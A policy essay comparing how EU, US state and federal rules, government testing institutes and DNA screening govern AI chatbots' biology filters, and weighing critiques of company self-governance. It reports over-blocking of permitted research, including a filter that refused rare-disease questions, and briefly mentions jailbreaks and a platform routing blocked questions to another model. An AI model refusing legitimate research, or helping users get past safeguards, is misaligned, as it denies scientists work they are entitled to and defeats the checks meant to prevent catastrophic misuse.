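The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an outside standard. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" on the EU market has had to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The company must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to meet these requirements for models they released before August 2025.

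The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It sets no minimum for the company's revenue. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a company can't avoid the law by publishing such a model's weights.

A duty to mitigate a risk is stronger than a duty to describe one's approach to it, but the Act doesn't specify how to mitigate it. The details are in a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which companies can choose to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

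That chapter lists four risks that a signatory must always assess, including the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may release a model only if the risk meets them. Its examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.

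Since these are only examples, even the Code doesn't strictly require a biology filter. But a company that rates its own model High for biological risk would struggle to explain why the risk was acceptable without one. The company still decides where to draw the line between yeast and dangerous viruses. It has to justify its safeguards to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which receives the framework and a report on each model. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a qualified one.

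The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to add safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. A company can still release a model without first getting a licence or other approval.

Fines for intentional or negligent breaches can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times SB 53's maximum for one violation. A single miss or successful jailbreak would not automatically be a breach, since the duty is to manage the risk and no filter is perfect. The Commission would have to show that the company had done too little to manage it.

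### What Washington has done

No federal statute requires a chatbot to have a biology filter. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the federal system in September as voluntary consultations between AI companies and officials.

The White House has put more effort into limiting state laws than into replacing them. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do that.

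Congress has considered overriding state AI laws at least twice in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would suspend those laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

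A Senate draft from September went much further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The duty of care would be a real change because it wouldn't depend on what a company has promised.

Neither draft had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. The effect on biology filters would depend heavily on the details of that standard. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so if Congress suspended the state laws without replacing them, a company's framework would go back to being an ordinary promise in the United States.

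The main federal biosecurity policy of the summer also gives chatbot companies no new duties. In July 2026 the White House stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous. According to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy applies if a federally funded scientist uses an AI model to design such an agent and plans to make it. It doesn't prohibit work that stays on the computer unless an "entity of concern" is involved. A group of officials from several agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

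Yet the federal government has already forced a leading model off the market. In June, an export control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. The directive concerned cybersecurity, and export controls are an imprecise way to correct a biology filter. But the episode shows that the government can stop a model without a law written for AI, if it is willing to use its existing powers.

### What government testers can do

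The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also part of the Commerce Department. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI itself has no power to demand access to a model or stop a release, but it can tell a company or the rest of the government about problems it finds.

The UK's AISI is in much the same position. It is a research body, not a regulator, and it tests closed models by agreement with the companies that own them. These agreements give it access that ordinary users, and academics testing refusals through an API, don't have. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given AISI unreleased versions of its biology safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance.

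The public sees much less. In late 2024, the British institute and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including their biological abilities. AISI also publishes general findings, such as how much more expert effort it takes to defeat biology safeguards than it used to. It gives the details of weaknesses to the company, which is sensible because publishing them would help attackers. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company fixed the problem before release.

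This kind of testing probably improves filters more than the state laws do, because the testers find specific faults that the company can fix. But the testing is voluntary, and a company that disliked the results could end it. In the United States, the main legal question would then be whether the company's published framework had promised such tests. In the EU, the Commission can require a company to let it test a model.

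### DNA orders: an outside standard for some buyers

A person who gets past a chatbot's filter still needs biological materials, so companies that make synthetic DNA to order can also check for misuse. This screening means comparing each order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking who the customer is.

In the United States, screening has been a condition of some federal money since the Biden administration. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a government page, recipients of federal life-science funding could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

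The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules under which federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening system hasn't cleared, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

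The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences, and test the screening systems by attacking them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But no US agency sets a standard that a chatbot's biology filter must meet, and CAISI can test a filter only if the company agrees.

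The policy's main change is that someone will now check suppliers, who previously vouched for themselves. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, 王 (2026) writes that the policy makes a voluntary practice mandatory. That slightly overstates the change, because the 2024 framework was already a condition of funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verification real progress but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

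The biggest gap is that the rules cover only federally funded work, not privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may still decide to screen everyone. Kevin Esvelt, who supplied the chatbot transcripts to The New York Times, welcomes the policy and hopes it will push suppliers to do so. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. A future president could also rewrite it.

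Only Congress can extend DNA synthesis screening to the whole market. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier selling to US customers and include audits, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI supported mandatory screening in a June open letter, also signed by leaders of US synthetic DNA companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bipartisan bills were still pending in both chambers in mid-November.

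By January 2026, the European Commission had also put screening in its biotechnology bill, and the UK was considering a mandate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories, but much less so for others.

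### The answers compared

The table is current as of December 2026. The last row covers DNA suppliers, so its answers are about screening orders rather than a chatbot's filter.

| Rule or body | In force | Must there be a filter? | Who decides what it blocks? | Who checks? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | The company | No required outside test; staff can report violations | Up to $1 million per violation if the company broke its framework or reporting duties |
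| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | The company | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois | From 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | The company | An independent auditor every year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
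| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Not by name, but the company must mitigate the risk | The company, subject to challenge by the Commission | The Commission's AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | Orders, withdrawal from the market, or fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US federal law | No statute on filters | No | The company | Voluntary consultations | No penalty specific to filters; export controls have stopped a model for other reasons |
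| CAISI and UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | No | The company | The institutes, with the company's consent | The company hears about it and may fix it |
| US DNA screening policy | Phased in until October 2027 | Yes, for suppliers to federally funded researchers | NIST | NIST | Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years |

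## Testing the charge of self-governance

Most of the laws that affect biology filters hold an AI company to promises it wrote itself, so critics can still call the filters self-governance. The company writes, applies and checks its own rules, and can change them. Critics would prefer external governance, in which a legislature, regulator or independent auditor does at least part of that work. But they don't all mean the same thing by the complaint, and some versions of it are much easier to defend than others.

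### Three separate claims

The mildest claim is that the filters are a form of self-governance. Anthropic calls its safety framework voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, adds that no US law required the company to build the classifier that caught the chikungunya grant application, or to tell the public about it. This is largely true, although California and the EU now impose some duties.

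A bolder claim is that self-governance isn't good enough for a danger this serious. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and publishing its five cases. But he called it bad news that these efforts were voluntary, and worse news that no US government policy requires anyone to assess leading models for biological risks to national security. According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar of Texas complained that the country was counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction.

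AI companies say much the same. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that governments must ultimately set the rules, not companies acting alone. Anthropic (2026) writes that "self-assessment is not enough" in proposals it calls the Advanced AI Framework.

The most extreme claim is that the filters are worthless because companies set them alone, and it is hard to find anyone who makes it in full. Fortune (2025) reports that some critics call Anthropic's strategy "safety theater", meaning good branding without a real commitment to safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who think AI companies' safety commitments are worth nothing. Both complaints are about promises, and a filter can work well even if the promise to keep it is weak. Zhang and colleagues came closer when they concluded that current safeguards do little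 to reduce dangerous use, but they based that on their trial with novices, not on who sets the rules.

The extreme claim doesn't follow from the other two, because a classifier catches the same requests whether a company or a parliament ordered it. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers that stopped most automated attacks, though no law required the classifiers. Self-governance matters more to whether a filter will still work as well next year, and whether anyone outside the company would notice if it didn't.

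The serious dispute is therefore about whether self-governance is adequate. The case against it has five premises:

1. One company writes the rule, runs the filter, grades it and can change it.
2. The company loses sales when it blocks customers but would bear only part of the harm from a miss.
3. The company's rule does not bind its rivals or the developers of open-weight models.
4. Outsiders cannot verify how well the filter works.
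5. Deciding which scientists may use a powerful tool is a public decision.

### One company writes, grades and changes the rule

Companies do change their rules often. Anthropic lists nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, was the most controversial. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that the company blamed heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

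This is strong evidence that a company can withdraw a safety promise when keeping it becomes expensive, but much weaker evidence about the biology filter. Anthropic kept its requirement for strong biology protections in the new version of its policy, and less than four months later it launched Fable 5 with a filter stricter than the policy required.

Google has recently revised its framework in the other direction. In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI researcher judges the April 2026 version an improvement, partly because the new "tracked" level makes Google assess and reduce some biological risks earlier. But Google still relies mainly on its own judgement. It says only that it may involve outside parties "as needed", and the framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

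The same post mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework meant to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. If a company makes a promise in its better-known policy but leaves it out of this framework, a regulator may have no power to enforce it. The framework is therefore a better guide than the policy to what the company must do.

The premise is true, and changes so far have both tightened and loosened restrictions. Whether future changes weaken the biology filter depends largely on what the company stands to gain or lose.

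### Who pays for each kind of mistake

If a filter misses a dangerous question, the result could harm huge numbers of people who have never used the chatbot. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the possible harm. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a loss worth about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar middle estimates, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

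No company would pay close to that amount, because California's fines are far smaller and a company can't pay more than it owns. In a hypothetical example, a stricter filter would cost a company $20 million a year in lost sales and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the company, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The filter is clearly worth having for the public, but the company would lose $15 million by installing it.

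That is the standard economic argument for regulating pollution, and it applies well to misses. But over-blocking also harms people who aren't customers. Blocking a vaccine researcher might lose the company a subscription, but it might also make patients wait longer for a vaccine. Because the company bears only part of the harm from either mistake, we can't tell from this argument which way its filter will err. A company that expects to be blamed for an attack, but not for a delayed vaccine, could easily block too much.

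Commercial pressure is real. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that his company was under an "incredible amount" of it, according to Fortune (2025). Mrinank Sharma, lead author on the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, later resigned from Anthropic and wrote of constant pressure there to set aside what matters most. Neither was talking specifically about the biology filter.

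Anthropic's handling of Fable 5 is evidence that companies don't always choose sales over safety. Anthropic knew that its launch filter would frustrate biologists, and it still kept professional research off Fable in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He is not a neutral witness, but in this case outsiders could see how the restrictions hindered users.

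A subtler profit motive could still explain some of the filter's strictness. Launching with a crude filter let Anthropic start selling Fable to customers outside biology sooner, and biologists are presumably a small share of its customers. Anthropic can also sell Mythos to the drug companies whose questions Fable's filter blocks. Still, many biologists can't get Mythos, so Anthropic must have lost some business by keeping the restriction. The premise identifies a real weakness in self-governance, but Fable shows that the weakness doesn't always lead to a loose filter.

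### Rivals that follow other rules

The evidence for this premise is strong. Companies' models refuse identical questions at widely different rates, and the group behind the chikungunya application used a platform that sent blocked questions to another company's model. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered them.

Amodei replies that good practice spreads, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the policy. Safety frameworks did spread in roughly this way. In May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first framework, Google became the third leading company to adopt one, and GovAI says such frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New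 York and the EU.

But competition can also lead the leading company to weaken its commitments. Anthropic gave its rivals' behaviour as one reason for dropping the pause commitment. A company can probably keep a cheap safeguard even if no rival copies it, but an expensive one is much harder to keep alone.

Outside rules would solve only part of this problem. A US law could bind OpenAI and Google, but it could not recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it would be hard to enforce against a developer that does no business in the country. Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development.

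A small company with a capable model and a weak filter would therefore be exempt. Anthropic has a reason to leave small companies out, because critics accuse it of wanting rules that only large companies can afford. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answers that his company tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and favour smaller competitors. Exempting small companies is fairer to them, but an attacker needs only one capable model with a weak filter. I expect this conflict between fairness and safety to get worse as capable models become cheaper to train.

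### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can partly verify a filter. Anyone with access to a model can count its refusals, and in the July study, Fable 5 blocked questions about rare diseases, though its documentation gave no reason to expect this. UK AISI and SecureBio have had deeper access with the companies' consent. But outsiders can't see how often the filter misses dangerous questions in real use or whether account monitoring works. They also have to rely heavily on the company's judgement of how dangerous the model would be without a filter.

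Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 is a good test of that judgement. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to design a new biological or chemical weapon. In a published review of the public evidence, outside reviewers agreed that this was probably right but were unhappy with how Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

The finding rested mostly on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. One automated test, on designing RNA sequences, may also have understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to computing that the reviewers valued at about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

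The reviewers worried most about the lack of outside checking. Anthropic had given third parties a near-final version of the model to assess for several other risks, including AI acting on its own, but it disclosed no such assessment for biology and chemistry. The reviewers thought an outsider should at least see the private data behind the finding and be able to ask questions about it.

The company seems to have reached the right answer, but its process might not catch a mistake. The reviewers accepted this level of testing for Mythos 5.1 but thought it would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

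Publishing more test results would solve only part of the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, examined eight AI companies' tests for biological risk and found that the most common were public question sets on which models soon scored close to the maximum. Scores that high are weak evidence of whether a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had started working with such evaluators. They could in principle discover that a classifier had been switched off for some customers, which refusal tests are unlikely to reveal. But Anthropic made this commitment voluntarily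 and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

### Who decides which scientists get access

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, objects to companies having this power at all. He told *Science* that a company like Anthropic can decide whether a type of research is dangerous and "then they can just shut it down" (Honigsbaum, 2026, *Regulate or die!*).

That overstates what Anthropic can do. It can withdraw access to Claude but can't close a laboratory, and the chikungunya research continued after the ban. Companies also often turn customers away without anyone calling it a public decision. Andersen's point would be much stronger if a few companies owned all the best tools and refused the same people. A scientist without those tools might fall so far behind that the refusal would effectively decide whether the research went ahead.

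Companies are also badly placed to judge the hardest cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that he would need much more context before linking any of Anthropic's five cases to a weapons programme, including the researcher's publications, the institution, its funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. A company can look up publications, but governments hold most of the intelligence. Koblentz also warned against reading too much into military links, since the US military pays for research on infectious diseases.

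This is a good argument for giving a public body the final say on exceptions for dangerous research, but a poor one for making officials approve every question about yeast. Public control also carries political risks. For example, the US government cut off health department scientists' access to Claude.

### Critics who think the danger is overstated

Some scientists reject the debate's assumption that chatbots add much to the danger. Andersen called many of Anthropic's examples "just basic research" with scary-sounding names. Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist who welcomed the new DNA screening policy, said he found the net effect of chatbots on biosecurity risk modest. Honigsbaum adds that turning a design into a weapon still takes an advanced laboratory and people willing to do dangerous experiments.

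Others who have studied the question are more worried. Andrew Weber, who read Anthropic's report before its release, called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists, 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years, Bettelheim and Owens report. The survey recorded experts' fears rather than testing chatbots, and the laboratory trials of 2025 found that AI gave novices little help. But nobody has run such a trial with the far stronger models of late 2026.

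If the sceptics are right, the filters prevent less harm than companies think, and over-blocking is the bigger problem. A law requiring strict filters would make that problem worse. But their view doesn't support leaving the decision to companies either, because a company that overestimates the danger will block useful research, and scientists have nobody else to appeal to. Andersen and Inglesby both have reason to want someone outside the company to check its judgement, though they would probably disagree about what the check would find.

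### The case for company control

A company can change a filter much faster than a government can change a law. Anthropic replaced Fable's launch filter in about two months, while the US government was 15 months late with its new rules on DNA screening. Two months may still be too slow if users find a serious mistake or an attacker finds a jailbreak.

The company also knows more, because it can see what users ask and test a new classifier on live traffic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei points out that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. He says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

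Secrecy is also harder for a government. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) notes that US agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons when they change binding rules. An open consultation on exactly which virus questions to block would be very useful to an attacker. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the general principle and the error rates it will accept, while keeping the test questions confidential.

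Officials might also block more than companies do. An official who allows a question that contributes to an attack could face a public inquiry, but is unlikely to face one over a vaccine delayed because questions were blocked. A fixed rule can also stay in force after it stops being useful, for instance if it keeps blocking help that every open-weight model already gives.

These are good reasons to let companies build their filters and adjust them from week to week, but not to let them judge how well the filters work. Aircraft makers know far more about their planes than officials do, yet a regulator must still approve the planes before they carry passengers.

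### What AI companies are asking for

Amodei made the same comparison in June 2026, when he called for testing modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, with government power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and a company could release its model anyway if the evaluation ran late. In September, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman joined Amodei in calling for rules across the industry.

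These appeals don't prove that the companies want to be constrained. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. Critics warn of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit. When Anthropic publicised a cyberattack in 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused it of seeking regulatory capture by scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence".

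Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, suspects the opposite motive. She wrote that AI companies want people to worry about imaginary bioweapons so that nobody looks closely at the safety of their products, and called this an attempt to evade regulation. Companies might want some rules and not others, so both suspicions could be partly right. But a legislator can't use either one to judge whether a particular proposal is good.

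Khan's objections are more useful because they concern the details. OpenAI says its plan would protect start-ups but doesn't say how capable a model must be before the rules apply or who pays for the tests. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it begins to compete with the largest companies.

### What each remedy would fix

The main proposals deal with different parts of the complaint, so no single one of them would answer it.

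| Proposal | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Outsiders could learn whether a company keeps its rules | The company may still write the rules |
| Mandatory evaluation | The company would no longer be the only judge of its model | Small and foreign developers might escape |
| Common standard for what to block | Companies could no longer each draw their own line | Someone would have to keep it up to date |
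| Government-run vetting with appeal | A public body would decide who gets an exception | Decisions could be slow or political |
| Incident reporting | Regulators would learn about failures | Reports come after the failure |
| Liability | The company would pay for more of the harm from a miss | Victims might struggle to prove the chatbot's role |
| Controls on materials and data | Protection would not depend on which chatbot someone used | The filter itself would be no better |

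An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor may question. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would write its own framework and report, and decide what to redact. Khan objects that the yearly audit would test whether the company followed its framework, not whether the report was complete or the redactions were justified. Anthropic's plan is stronger here because an independent evaluator would see the full risk report, publish its own view of the danger and say whether the redactions were appropriate. That would have filled the gap that reviewers found in the Mythos 5.1 assessment. Anthropic also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient.

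Mandatory evaluation is effective only if someone can act on a bad result. OpenAI would let each company decide whether to release its model. Anthropic offers several ways to let an agency stop a release, with limits such as requiring the agency to go to court first. Either plan would need an agency with enough skilled staff. Khan suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could run the tests itself, which might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

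Neither company's plan would address over-blocking or set a common standard for what a chatbot should refuse. Fable's launch filter would have passed easily, because an agency would check for catastrophic risk and not for unanswered questions about sick children. A better standard would limit both errors, for example by requiring a filter to block at least 90% of a confidential set of dangerous questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Experts would still argue about borderline cases such as antivenoms, but BioTIER's specialists agreed on more than 500 prompts.

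For exceptions to the filters, GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes that scientists should have to show good laboratory safety before they can use models with high-risk biological abilities. A certificate that every company accepted would help a small institute that can't negotiate with each of them, though it might shut out laboratories that can't afford to meet the requirements. Scientists would also need a way to challenge a rejection. Anthropic's plan lets AI developers quickly contest an agency's decisions in court, but it offers no similar process to a virologist whom a developer turns away.

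The usefulness of incident reporting depends on how an incident is defined. For biology, Anthropic's proposed definition has the same gap as California's, because it mainly covers harm that has already happened. GovAI recommends a central register that also includes near misses, which would let one company learn from another's mistake before anyone was hurt. But definitions can take years to settle. Khan points out that the US still had no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports.

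Liability most directly addresses the mismatch between what a company could lose and what the public could lose. OpenAI opposes blanket legal immunity for severe harms, and Anthropic says that following federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. But it might be impossible to prove that an epidemic would not have happened without a particular chatbot's answer. Liability could also make over-blocking worse, because a company might be sued for helping an attacker but probably not for refusing to help a vaccine researcher.

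Controls on materials and data are the only proposal on the list that would still work against someone with an unfiltered open-weight model. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report from the research organisation RAND with nine measures of this broader kind. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access to the biological datasets that are easiest to misuse, so that only legitimate scientists get them. This could slow research, and some scientists would face the same vetting problems with data that they now face with chatbots.

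The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as which proposals it picks. It could cancel state AI laws in a single sentence, while testing methods and qualified evaluators will take years to develop. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state laws first, there could be a period when neither the state nor the federal system works. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the toughest in Anthropic's proposal. OpenAI also wants a full federal system in place before Congress cancels state laws, but its plan describes that system in much less detail than the system would need to work.
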